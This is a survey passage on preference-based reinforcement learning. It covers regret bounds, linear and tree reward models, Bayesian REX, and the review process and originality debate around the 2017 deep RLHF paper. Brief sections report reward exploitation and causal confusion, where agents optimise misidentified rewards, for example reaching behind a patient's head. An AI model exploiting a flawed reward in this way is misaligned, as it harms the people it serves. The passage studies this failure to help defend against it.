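Every trial on a physical robot takes time, and a bad one can break something, so a person often stands by to take over. Some recent methods treat each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses these preferences to lower the estimated value of the moves that led to the takeover, even if the attempt ended in success. On five tasks with a real arm, the average success rate rose by 24.5% and training converged 1.3 times as fast. *OHP-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to three tasks on another arm.

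Both methods get a comparison without pausing to ask for one, and the two actions start from the same state, as most methods before 2017 required. But the person has to be able to do the task, at least briefly, so these methods lose one of the original advantages of comparisons, which was that a judge could teach a robot a task that no person can perform.

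## 2019 to 2026: where linear, tabular and tree-shaped rewards remain in use

After 2017, some researchers kept using simple reward models such as weighted sums of features, tables and decision trees. In 2026, for example, Mirenzi and Admoni assumed a weighted sum when they worked out how much a robot learns from each answer. With a simple model, it is easier to prove how fast an agent will learn, and measuring how uncertain the reward is takes less computation. A person may also be able to read the reward and find its mistakes.

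### What a regret bound promises

A regret bound limits how much reward an agent can lose while it learns, compared with following the best policy from the start. (Knox and colleagues use "regret" for the shortfall of a single clip.) The bound covers a whole class of tasks, whereas an experiment shows only that a method worked on a few. If the total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the agent never improves, but if it grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per step halves each time T quadruples.

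Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first regret bound in this area. Their agent keeps a table with one reward for each combination of S states and A actions, so a run's features are the number of times it visited each combination. The agent also estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Each round has four steps:

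1. Draw one reward table and one set of transition probabilities from the agent's current beliefs, and compute the best policy for them.
2. Draw again, independently, to get a second policy.
3. Run each policy for h steps and ask the user which run was better.
4. Update the beliefs about rewards and transitions.

While the agent is uncertain, the two policies tend to differ, so the user sees varied behaviour. As the agent becomes more certain, both policies approach the best one, and exploration decreases without a preset schedule. Novoseller and colleagues consider the 2012 method of Wilson and colleagues the closest to theirs. It also drew pairs from a probability distribution, but one over policies.

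Bayesian linear regression turns the answers into beliefs about rewards. Let xᵢ be the second run's feature totals minus the first's, and let yᵢ be ½ if the user prefers the second run and −½ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where M = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the prior. The agent draws its reward tables from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance proportional to M⁻¹.

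The same arithmetic applies to the delivery robot's two features. The judge prefers three parcels and one closed door to one parcel and two closed doors, a difference of (2, −1). With λ = 1, the estimate becomes 0.17 for a parcel and −0.08 for a door. Ignoring the common factor, the variance falls from 1 to 1/6 in the direction (2, −1) but stays at 1 in the direction (1, 2), because the answer gave no information about it. The next samples will therefore differ mostly in whether they score parcels and closed doors both as good or both as bad, and the agent will try runs that differ in that direction.

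### The first bound and its assumptions

With probability 1 − δ, where δ is a setting of the regression, the regret of Dueling Posterior Sampling grows at the asymptotic rate

S√(2AT log A)

This is an average over the tasks that the agent's prior allows. The proof makes these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every run lasts h steps.
- The user's score for a run is the sum of fixed but unknown rewards for its steps.
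- The probability of preferring a run rises in a straight line with its lead, instead of following the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve.
- The agent knows an upper limit on the overall size of the rewards.

The straight line is a strong assumption because a probability can't exceed 1. With a slope of 1, no two runs can differ by more than half a point.

The proof compares the square of the reward the agent expects to lose in a round with the information it expects to gain about the best policy. Novoseller and colleagues show that the ratio of the first to the second eventually stays below SA/2, so the agent can expect to lose a lot of reward in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot about the best policy. The total information it can gain is limited because there are at most A^(Sh) policies. Together, the two limits give regret that grows with √T.

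This is harder to prove with preferences than with numeric rewards. If both runs visit a bad state equally often, the agent loses reward in both but learns nothing about that state from the preference between them. Standard proofs for linear problems assume that the agent learns from everything that reduces its reward, so Novoseller and colleagues couldn't reuse them.

The bound is loose when there are few answers. With six states and two actions, it is about 10√T after T steps. In a round of two 50-step runs, the agent can lose at most one point, or 0.01 per step, however badly it behaves. The bound falls below that maximum only after a million steps, or 10,000 answers. Even then it isn't strictly a guarantee, because the rate is asymptotic.

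In practice the algorithm learned much faster. Novoseller and colleagues tested it 100 times on each of three simulated problems: a six-state river with a small reward at the wrong end, random tasks with ten states and five actions, and the underpowered car on a 10-by-10 grid. It clearly beat Wirth and Fürnkranz's earlier method (every-visit preference Monte Carlo) and did almost as well as an algorithm that received the true rewards. On the river, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones, because the noise helped the agent leave the end with the small reward.

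### Linear scores for whole trajectories

A table of rewards can't generalise from one state to another. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) instead gives each trajectory a score, w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a vector of d known features of the whole trajectory, and uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry model. The features don't have to be sums over steps. One of them could record a second visit to the same state, for example, and the best policy may then have to remember which states it has visited.

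In the simpler version of the algorithm, the agent is given the transition probabilities and can calculate the average features of any policy. In each round it fits the weights w by maximum likelihood and discards every policy that another one beats by more than the remaining uncertainty. It then picks the two remaining policies whose average features differ most in a direction where the weights are still uncertain, runs both, and asks for a preference.

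With high probability, the regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

d√T

multiplied by a logarithm and by constants that depend on the limits for the features and weights. The number of states doesn't appear in the theorem, although the abstract adds factors called S and H. No algorithm can do much better in d and T, because a lower bound of the same order holds for simpler linear problems.

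One of the constants, κ, can be huge. It is the inverse of the Bradley-Terry curve's slope where the curve is flattest. If the largest possible lead is 0, κ is 4, but if it is 10, κ is about 22,000. When one run is far better than another, almost every answer is the same, so the answers contain little information about the size of the gap. Pacchiano and colleagues treat κ as fixed when they call the bound nearly optimal.

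Apart from such constants, the agent needs about d²/ε² rounds to bring its average loss down to ε. For the 700 features of the 2016 swing-up task, d² alone is 490,000, but Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's agent received 41 answers. The bound has to hold for the worst possible weights, and the pendulum's reward was far from the worst case.

If the agent also has to learn the transitions, the bound gains terms that grow with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of a run, which rules out useful guarantees when the states are Atari screens. The algorithm is also impractical as written because it has to search all policies that depend on the past.

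### Do the proofs cover neural networks?

Later theorems allow much more general rewards. *Human-in-the-loop*, by Xiaoyu Chen, Zhong and co-authors (2022), requires the class of possible reward functions to have a low "eluder dimension". This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which the scores of the earlier trajectories never determine the score of the next. For a linear model, it is close to the number of features.

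Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement. They mainly study agents that receive a single number at the end of each run, and then extend the result to Bradley-Terry preferences. The designer supplies one class of candidate rewards and one of candidate Q-functions. If a class has d parameters, the number of runs needed to come within ε of the best policy is of the order of

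C · d · H³ / ε²

Here H is the number of steps in a run, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. C is the coverability, which measures how much the states and actions visited can vary from policy to policy. It is low if a single distribution over states and actions roughly covers what every policy visits. If a run consists of 20 choices between two actions, and every sequence of choices leads to a different state, C is 2²⁰, or about a million.

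The theorem has two more conditions. The classes must contain the true reward and the true Q-function, at least approximately. Some class must also contain the result of updating any candidate Q-function by one step under any candidate reward.

Formally, a neural network with a fixed layout can serve as such a class, but the theorem doesn't describe a network trained by gradient descent. The algorithm has to find the best candidate in the whole class in every round, and Chen and colleagues call such optimisation computationally inefficient. Gradient descent may stop at a poor fit, and their analysis doesn't include that error. The formula's figures are also far larger than those used in practice. For the roughly 64,000 weights of the 2017 Atari network and ε = 0.1, it gives 6.4 million runs even with C and H set to 1, while Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons.

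Unlike most practical systems, the algorithm also chooses the reward and the Q-function together, favouring pairs that predict a high return and still fit the data. Chen and colleagues show that an agent can fail if it fits the reward first and then explores optimistically with the result. In their worst case, the agent gets stuck in a region where it collects no useful data, so no number of samples is enough. Christiano and colleagues fit the reward separately and their agents still learned, but no theorem of this kind explains why.

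Some rewards are impractical to learn without feedback on each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with known transitions and a d-dimensional reward that is nearly linear. About d²/ε² runs are enough if the agent sees a reward after each step, but the number grows exponentially in d if it sees only the total. They prove that these tasks are as hard as finding the weights of a single ReLU, the unit max(0, w · x − b) from which many networks are built. If b is large, the output is zero for almost every input, so the agent sees only zeros until it happens to try the right direction. Chen and colleagues regard preferences as weaker feedback than totals, so asking for comparisons is unlikely to help.

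### A linear last layer for Atari

Bayesian methods became difficult with deep reward networks because a sampler has to try many sets of weights, and the network has to process every frame again for each set. Christiano and colleagues used only three networks instead.

Brown and co-authors (2020) found a way around this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network on auxiliary tasks that need no human labels, to compress each Atari screen into a short list of features. It then freezes the network and uses preferences between demonstrations to learn only the weights of a reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

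This is the linear model of the earlier methods, except that a network produces the features. The program runs the network over each demonstration once and stores the total of each feature. To test a new set of weights, it multiplies each total by its weight, adds the products for each demonstration, and puts the sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. With 64 features, comparing two demonstrations takes 128 multiplications, regardless of their length.

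Brown and co-authors report drawing 100,000 samples in five minutes on a personal laptop. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann's 2016 sampler was at least four times as fast, but for much smaller tasks. Agents trained with rewards from Brown and co-authors' method played Atari games without access to the score, and matched or outperformed leading imitation methods that learned a single reward.

Researchers can also use the samples to judge a policy by how badly it might do. Suppose 90 of 100 sampled rewards give a policy 10 points and the other 10 give it −15. Its average is 7.5, which beats a policy that gets 6 points under every sample. But under the worst 5% of samples, the first policy gets −15 and the second still gets 6. Brown and co-authors use such lower bounds to rank policies and to detect reward exploitation, where a policy's predicted score may be high but depends on a doubtful part of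 the reward.

This method captures uncertainty only about the last layer. If the frozen network gives a harmless screen and a disastrous one the same features, every sampled reward scores them equally, so the method shows no uncertainty about the difference. The clusters used by Akrour and colleagues in 2012 had the same weakness. An ensemble of complete networks is slower and much coarser, but its members can learn different features.

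### Rewards that a pilot could read

A reward tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. Each path ends in a leaf with one reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) compared such trees with neural networks on simulated flying tasks. The two papers contain the same table of results, so they count as one experiment.

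Gradient descent can't choose the questions, because a small change to a rule usually changes no prediction at all. The program builds the tree in stages instead:

1. It gives each trajectory a total score that best explains the preferences under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. It divides each total by the length of the trajectory. A leaf's reward is the average of these per-step scores over all the steps that fall into the leaf.
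3. It adds the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, and repeats this until no single question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
4. It removes questions again, weighing errors against a small penalty for every leaf.

The second stage is a crude form of credit assignment. Suppose four steps in a leaf come from a trajectory worth 1 point per step, and twelve come from a trajectory worth 0. The leaf's reward is the average, 4/16 = 0.25, whether or not anything good happened there. Bewley and colleagues found this averaging more robust than several cleverer schemes. The third stage counts wrong answers directly. Wirth and colleagues had called this the ideal objective in 2016 but could only approximate it.

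Once its questions are fixed, a tree is a linear model with one feature per leaf, equal to 1 inside the leaf and 0 elsewhere. But the learning algorithm uses the judge's answers to choose the questions, so these features depend on the preferences, unlike the features of 2016. The designer still supplies the measurements that the questions can use. Here, engineers chose 30 measurements, including distances, angles, speed and thrust.

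In the first task the aircraft had to turn and follow another in formation. In the second it had to chase one that flew erratically, and in the third to approach a runway. A simulated judge gave 1,000 error-free answers about 200 trajectories. The table shows how far performance fell below that of an agent with the true reward, on a scale where 1 is as bad as random flying. The figures are medians of ten runs:

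| Task | Network | Tree, splits by wrong answers | Tree, older splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The networks did best on every task, but the newer trees came fairly close with about 20 leaves. The gap was largest on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features, possibly because a tree can only approximate a linear function in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as rewards become less linear, but say that three tasks aren't enough to confirm it.

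Both kinds of model could learn from a quarter of the answers or trajectories without a major drop in performance, and the judge could get about 20% of the answers wrong before performance suffered much. Networks usually still performed better, though often by a smaller margin.

### Was the function class the only difference?

Bewley and colleagues tried to build the network version "so that only the model architecture varies". Both versions used the same planning algorithm, the same way of choosing pairs and the same judge. But the network minimised the Bradley-Terry loss by gradient descent, while the tree counted wrong answers and averaged scores within leaves. The program also regrew the tree from scratch after every episode but kept training the same network. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from how each model was fitted rather than from its architecture.

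Bewley and colleagues did not compare against a plain linear model, although one could have represented the true reward on Follow exactly and been trained with the same loss and procedure as the network. They mention linear rewards only as an earlier approach too inflexible for complex tasks.

Novoseller and colleagues changed less between their versions. They tested three reward models in the same algorithm, one a linear table and two based on Gaussian processes, which let similar states share information. The Gaussian processes often did best, even though the regret bound doesn't cover them. This is evidence that sharing information between states helps, but none of the three models is a neural network. Neither experiment used images, so neither tests learning features from raw pixels, the ability that mattered most on Atari.

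### What the tree revealed

Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. The true reward was for staying 20 units from the target, keeping it in sight and flying upright, with a penalty of 100 for dropping below an altitude of 50. The tree captured the altitude limit, and the agent flew below it in only 8 of 500 flights.

The tree had not learned the right distance. Its smallest distance threshold was 43.3, so its splits did not separate a safe distance of 20 from a near collision. An engineer could see this from the rules before a bad flight occurred. One leaf also gave a high reward for being very far from the target. It contained a single step from one of the best trajectories in the data, and the averaging had probably given that step too much credit.

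The reasons for a reward are just as easy to trace. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one trajectory had visited that leaf and the other had visited the neighbouring leaf, and the judge always preferred the second. A user who disagreed with the rule could review those 49 answers.

No pilot gave preferences or read the reward trees in either study. Pilots may disagree with one another or answer less consistently than the judges used in these studies. Nobody has tested whether pilots could find the mistakes in a 20-leaf tree that the researchers could find by comparing it with the true reward.

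### Right about the answers, wrong about the task

On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the judge's preferences more accurately than the networks did, and yet their agents flew worse. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied much more extreme cases. They trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated preferences for three robot tasks, and made sure that the inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one, with three runs of each:

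| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad agent a higher score than the good one. On the reaching task, for example, the bad agent scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. Poor reinforcement learning therefore can't explain these failures.

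In the feeding task, for example, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the signed difference in position shrank along with the distance, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference instead. When the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, both measures are 10, and at the mouth both are 0. But 10 cm behind the mouth, the distance is 10 again while the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward is higher for moving the spoon towards the back of the head than for feeding the patient.

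Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model relies on something that merely accompanies the cause of the judge's preference. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the narrower term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in a reward model. Testing on new pairs doesn't reveal the problem if those pairs come from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, and the agent stops behaving that way once it starts optimising.

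A linear model would also have failed, because it can't represent distance when given only the signed difference. The network could represent distance but still learned the wrong rule. A designer could have helped by supplying the distance as a feature. The engineers in the flying experiment did this, since many of their 30 measurements were distances or absolute angles.

Leaving features out can also help. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force of the movement, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. As Tien and colleagues removed these distractors step by step, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed, and dramatically once all were gone, while accuracy on new pairs rose only slightly. Deep learning was meant to replace the hand-picked features of older methods, but these had kept irrelevant inputs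 out of the reward, at least where the designer knew which inputs were irrelevant.

Bewley and colleagues cite the same study's finding that larger reward models are at greater risk of causal confusion, and give this as one reason to prune their trees. But even the small 17-leaf chase tree used features that played no part in the true reward. These features did no visible harm, and some may have guided the agent, for instance by penalising it when it was moving away from its target.

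Tien and colleagues collected all their preferences before training the agents, so the judge never saw a robot spinning its arm or reaching behind a patient's head. They recommend collecting new preferences during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They also had to infer what the networks had learned from saliency maps, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. According to the maps, the reward for the reaching task rose with the speed of one joint, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

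## How claims of novelty are judged in this area

Christiano and colleagues said they had scaled up an existing approach, and two of their three reviewers objected that it already existed. Both sides had the facts right but disagreed about whether scaling up is enough of a contribution. The answer depends on what a conference counts as original and on which reviewers happen to get the paper.

### Kinds of novelty

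Papers on preference-based reinforcement learning have claimed at least six kinds of novelty:

| What is new | Example | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning a policy from comparisons alone (2011) | An earlier paper on the same problem |
| Algorithm | The policy step of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) | An earlier procedure with the same steps, perhaps under another name |
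| Combination | Their method as a whole | An earlier system that joined the same parts |
| Scale | Learning from Atari screens (2017) | An older method that copes with tasks of that size |
| Evidence | The finding of Tien and colleagues that accurate reward models can train bad agents | An earlier experiment with the same result, or a flaw in this one |
| Theory | The regret bound of Novoseller and colleagues | An earlier proof under equally weak assumptions |

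Most of these claims can be tested by searching earlier papers. A claim about scale also needs an experiment, because it implies that older methods would fail on the larger task, and often nobody has tried them there. Earlier researchers may have avoided large tasks because their methods couldn't handle them, or because they were interested in something else. In 2017 the reason probably differed between the Atari games and the simulated robots.

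In the comments that NIPS published, Reviewer 3 notes that the authors call scaling up their main contribution, but gives it little weight.

### Instructions to reviewers

The large machine-learning conferences now define originality broadly. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) tells its 2026 reviewers that originality doesn't have to mean an entirely new method. A new combination of known techniques can count if the authors explain the reasoning behind it. NeurIPS considers new insights from evaluating existing methods and improvements in efficiency or fairness equally valuable.

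ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives almost the same guidance for 2026, but adds that originality may come from removing restrictive assumptions from earlier theory. Its reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately from 1 to 4, then give an overall grade from 1 to 6. ICML's descriptions of the three accepting grades mainly cover impact, technical quality and evaluation, and don't mention originality. Only the description of the lowest grade mentions "well-known results". A reviewer could therefore rate a paper's originality as fair and still recommend accepting it.

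Reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have to decide whether a submission contributes new knowledge and enough value to the community. It doesn't need to beat the best existing results. Authors needn't compare their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline, or with preprints that haven't appeared at a peer-reviewed venue. This is fair to authors in a fast-moving field, but it means reviewers can count a method as new even if it isn't the first of its kind.

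None of the three conferences says whether scaling up a known method counts as original. Scaling fits most easily under significance, where NeurIPS asks whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. To count as original too, a scaling paper would have to show something beyond the fact that the larger system works. The 2017 paper arguably did, since its experiments showed that people generally have to keep answering queries while the agent learns.

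NeurIPS also adjusts its standards to the type of contribution, which authors choose when they submit. A "Use-Inspired" paper may apply existing methods in a new context but should analyse why particular choices work there. A "Concept & Feasibility" paper needs highly novel ideas. A negative result has to contradict a widely held belief. NeurIPS's example of a result that doesn't meet this standard is that a linear classifier can't separate a nonlinear boundary, which is provable and important but would surprise nobody.

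The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) goes further and doesn't require the method studied to be novel at all, according to its *Acceptance Criteria*. The claims need convincing evidence, and the findings should interest some of the journal's readers. If the evidence falls short, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. But TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* rule out papers that wrongly claim novelty over published work. Authors can therefore publish a modest advance, provided they don't overstate its novelty. Novelty still matters for prestige, since TMLR's "Featured" label is for significant, novel contributions.

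These rules are recent, so they can't show that Reviewers 2 and 3 broke the rules of 2017. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, has let authors report a reviewer who calls a paper "not novel" without giving references. The editor in charge then judges whether the complaint has merit. Such a rule would have allowed a complaint about Reviewer 2, who named no earlier paper, but not about Reviewer 3, who cited the 2016 method.

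### Simple ideas and traceable gains

Michael Black, a computer-vision researcher, thinks reviewers often mistake complexity or hard work for novelty. In *Novelty in Science*, Black (2022) considers the complaint that a paper changes only one term in a loss function. He replies that the change is new by definition if nobody had thought of it before, and that the insight was to realise that such a small change could have a large effect.

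Black gives a similar answer to the complaint that a paper only combines two well-known ideas. Good ideas tend to look obvious once explained, so a reviewer should judge an idea as it would have looked before anyone had it. Black's early work combined robust statistics with Markov random fields, a type of probability model. He writes that the connection seems obvious now, but nobody had made it before.

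Black's argument is a good reply to Reviewer 2, who called the 2017 method trivial partly because extending the earlier systems had seemed easy. It's a weaker reply to Reviewer 3, because Black defends ideas that nobody else had. The idea of a deep reward model was already in circulation by 2017, and Christiano and colleagues' contribution was mostly to make it work.

Black also argues that a simple idea which beats the best existing method is probably not trivial. That seems right, but then the evidence for the idea's importance comes from its results, so a reader needs to know that the idea caused them. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that many papers introduce several changes at once without testing them separately. Readers may then think that every change was necessary, when a single one produced the whole gain.

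Sometimes none of the advertised changes produces the improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and co-authors showing that a series of published gains in language modelling came from better tuning of the training settings rather than from new network designs. When Melis and co-authors compared the designs on equal terms, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

The two essays agree more than they first appear to. If a paper changes one thing, its gain is easy to trace. Both essays also describe a bad incentive to make work look more complicated. Black's students suggest doing this so that reviewers will value their ideas more, and an experienced colleague once told Lipton that his paper needed more equations. Lipton and Steinhardt add that real advances often come from applying existing methods to interesting new tasks, which fairly describes the 2017 work.

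They don't treat ablation as a complete answer, though. It can take too much computing time, and researchers can also learn how a method works by studying its errors or testing it under changed conditions. Christiano and colleagues ran several ablations, but none of them replaced the deep reward model with a linear one. The ablations were useful to people who wanted to build such a system, but they didn't settle the dispute with Reviewer 3.

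Other critics would give novelty less weight. Princeton CITP's *How to constructively review a research paper* attributes the emphasis on it to career incentives, because hiring and promotion committees reward cleverness and publication in venues that select for it. Cohen (2017), in *How should novelty be valued in science?*, recommends looking for predictive power instead. The 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning from human preferences does fairly well by that standard. It warned that agents go wrong if judges stop answering too early, and the tests with frozen reward models supported this a year later.

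### Would another committee have agreed?

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers measured how much the conference's decisions depend on the choice of reviewers by giving about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. In 2021, they didn't tell the committees about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets of results.

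| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The figures for random decisions come from a short calculation. If each committee accepts a share p of the papers by lottery, the chance that exactly one of them accepts a given paper is

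2p(1 − p)

In 2021 the average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so two committees choosing independently at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. They were much better at agreeing on what to reject than on what to accept.

Some of the disagreements were close calls. The people who recommended each decision also noted whether it could have gone the other way. If these close calls count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But in 24 cases, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

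The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

In a separate survey the same year, NeurIPS asked authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better, which suggests that reviewers don't disagree only because they know too little about a paper.

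If reviewing in 2017 was about as noisy as in 2014 and 2021, a second committee would have rejected a typical accepted paper about half the time. The decision to accept the 2017 paper, like a decision to reject it, would therefore be weak evidence about whether Reviewers 2 and 3 were right. The experiments compared overall decisions, not ratings of originality, so they can't show how much of the noise comes from disputes over novelty.

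More recently, *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise from ICLR's records for 2017 to 2025, without sending any paper to a second committee. Its simulation with three reviewers per committee matches the 23.0% disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021. This is only a rough check because it compares two different conferences, but it suggests that NeurIPS isn't unusual.

### Could software judge novelty more consistently?

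Research on how reviewers judge originality is newer. *Are We Truly Innovating?* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 review reports from leading AI venues. It describes these judgements as opaque, inconsistent and often based on incomplete comparisons with earlier work.

Language models might help with the comparison. *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (2025) presents a program that extracts the content of a submission, searches for related papers and has a language model rank them, and then uses the results to assess the submission's novelty. The study uses 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, annotated with their human reviewers' judgments of novelty.

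A program that assesses novelty can search far more papers than a reviewer has time to read. It might well have found that Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had rescored old experience in 2016, which *PEBBLE*, the off-policy method of 2021, doesn't mention in its main text. But if reviewers often disagree about novelty, their verdicts are a flawed test of the program, because matching them perfectly would also mean reproducing their inconsistency. The search for earlier work is easier to test, because someone can open the paper and see whether the method is in it. Whether the new method differs enough from the earlier one to deserve publication is still a matter of judgement.

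### The route to language models

Three OpenAI papers brought the 2017 method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) fitted a reward model to people's choices of the best of four pieces of text, then used its scores to train a language model, which was penalised for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the approach to summaries, and people preferred the results to the human-written summaries in the dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to the many kinds of request that users make. People preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year.

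### Does later influence prove novelty?

Reviewer 1, who expected the paper to get a lot of attention, made a better forecast than Reviewers 2 and 3. But those two could have been wrong about the paper's importance and still right that most of the algorithm already existed.

One way to test the inference is to look at what the language-model papers kept from the 2017 paper. They kept the Bradley-Terry formula and the plan of fitting a reward to comparisons and then training a policy on it, both of which predate that paper. They also kept a deep network as the reward model, but built it from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Most of its features therefore came from that text, whereas most of the 2017 reward model's features came from the preferences. They dropped comparisons between clips with different starting states, because people compare several answers to the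 same prompt.

The later papers reused both old and new parts of the 2017 paper, and they dropped or changed some of the new ones. Their success therefore doesn't show which parts of the 2017 paper were original.

Christiano also co-authored all three language-model papers, so part of the influence is one group continuing its own research. The method is still useful, and many other laboratories later adopted it. But a group with large models, plenty of computing power and paid judges could have made an unoriginal method famous too.

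Judging novelty by influence can also miss work that was new. Wilson and colleagues showed judges short stretches of behaviour in 2012, and Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann rescored old experience in 2016. Later papers made both ideas much more prominent by using them on larger problems.

### How later accounts divide the credit

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF back to the work of two groups in 2011, so by their account the 2017 paper belongs to an existing line of work.

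*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) goes back much further. It traces the roots of reward models to fields such as economics and optimal control, and questions the assumption that a machine can treat human preferences as a quantity to maximise. In a history that long, the change from linear to deep reward models is a detail. The paper explains where the assumptions came from but is less useful for deciding who first made the technique work on a hard task.

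In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano himself asked how different things would have been without the work. He argued that RLHF had made only a modest commercial difference by then, because training on good examples worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that somebody else would have developed it.

Christiano had a reason to favour the conclusion that others would soon have done the same work. He was answering critics who thought that RLHF research had done harm by speeding up AI development, and he bears less responsibility for the consequences if the work would soon have been done without him. Researchers rarely play down their own priority, but the fact that he did so here makes his statement less credible than it might seem to.

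### Would others soon have done the same?

There is some evidence that other researchers would have applied deep networks to learning from human feedback without the 2017 preprint by Christiano and colleagues. All the components existed by 2016, deep reinforcement learning was spreading quickly, and both Wirth's dissertation and the 2017 survey pointed towards deep networks. *Deep TAMER*, released by Warnell and colleagues in September 2017, a few months after the preprint, trained a deep network on a person's live feedback to play the Atari game Bowling. The person signalled approval or disapproval instead of comparing clips, but the step from small problems to screen images was similar.

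The survey's advice to use deep learning may partly reflect hindsight, since the survey was finalized in November 2017 and discusses the deep method, which had already succeeded. Only statements from before June 2017, when the deep method's preprint came out, can show what specialists expected without knowing that it worked.

There is also some evidence that the method was hard to get working. Rahtz needed eight months to get a simpler version working, even with the published paper. A group without it might have decided that the approach didn't work and given up. A delay of a year or two still seems more likely than a delay of ten, though this can't be tested.

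Even if others would soon have done the same work, that wouldn't make the 2017 work less new. Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in the same year, so the field would have started even if one of them had done nothing. Nobody concludes from this that neither group had a new idea. If the same work would have appeared soon anyway, a paper made little difference to the world, but it could still have been first.

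### A procedure, applied to PEBBLE

Someone who wants to assess a claim of novelty in this area could work through four steps:

1. Find the nearest earlier work, separately for each part that the paper presents as new.
2. Compare the old and new methods on the same tasks, with the same judge, the same number of answers and equal effort in tuning.
3. Remove the new part and see whether the gain disappears.
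4. Ask what people can do with the method that they couldn't do before.

*PEBBLE*, by Lee, Smith and Abbeel, is a useful test case because it explicitly claims to show for the first time that off-policy learning, together with a period of practice before any queries, can make learning from human feedback significantly more efficient.

Ibarz and colleagues had already kept old rewards up to date in a deep off-policy system in 2018, as the 2016 method had with a linear model, so the relabelling isn't a new technique. The practice period is at least a new use of an old idea, and its nearest precedent is the 2011 exploration bonus of Akrour and colleagues.

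Lee and colleagues compared *PEBBLE* and the 2017 method each with its own reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. This doesn't fully match the two methods, because a slightly wrong reward may harm one algorithm more than the other. A comparison with the 2018 method would have been more relevant, but that method chooses from a short list of joystick moves and couldn't control a robot's joints without changes.

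In the ablation tests on the four-legged robot, both of the parts emphasized in the paper contributed to performance. Lipton and Steinhardt ask for this kind of evidence, though it would be stronger if the result were repeated on other robots.

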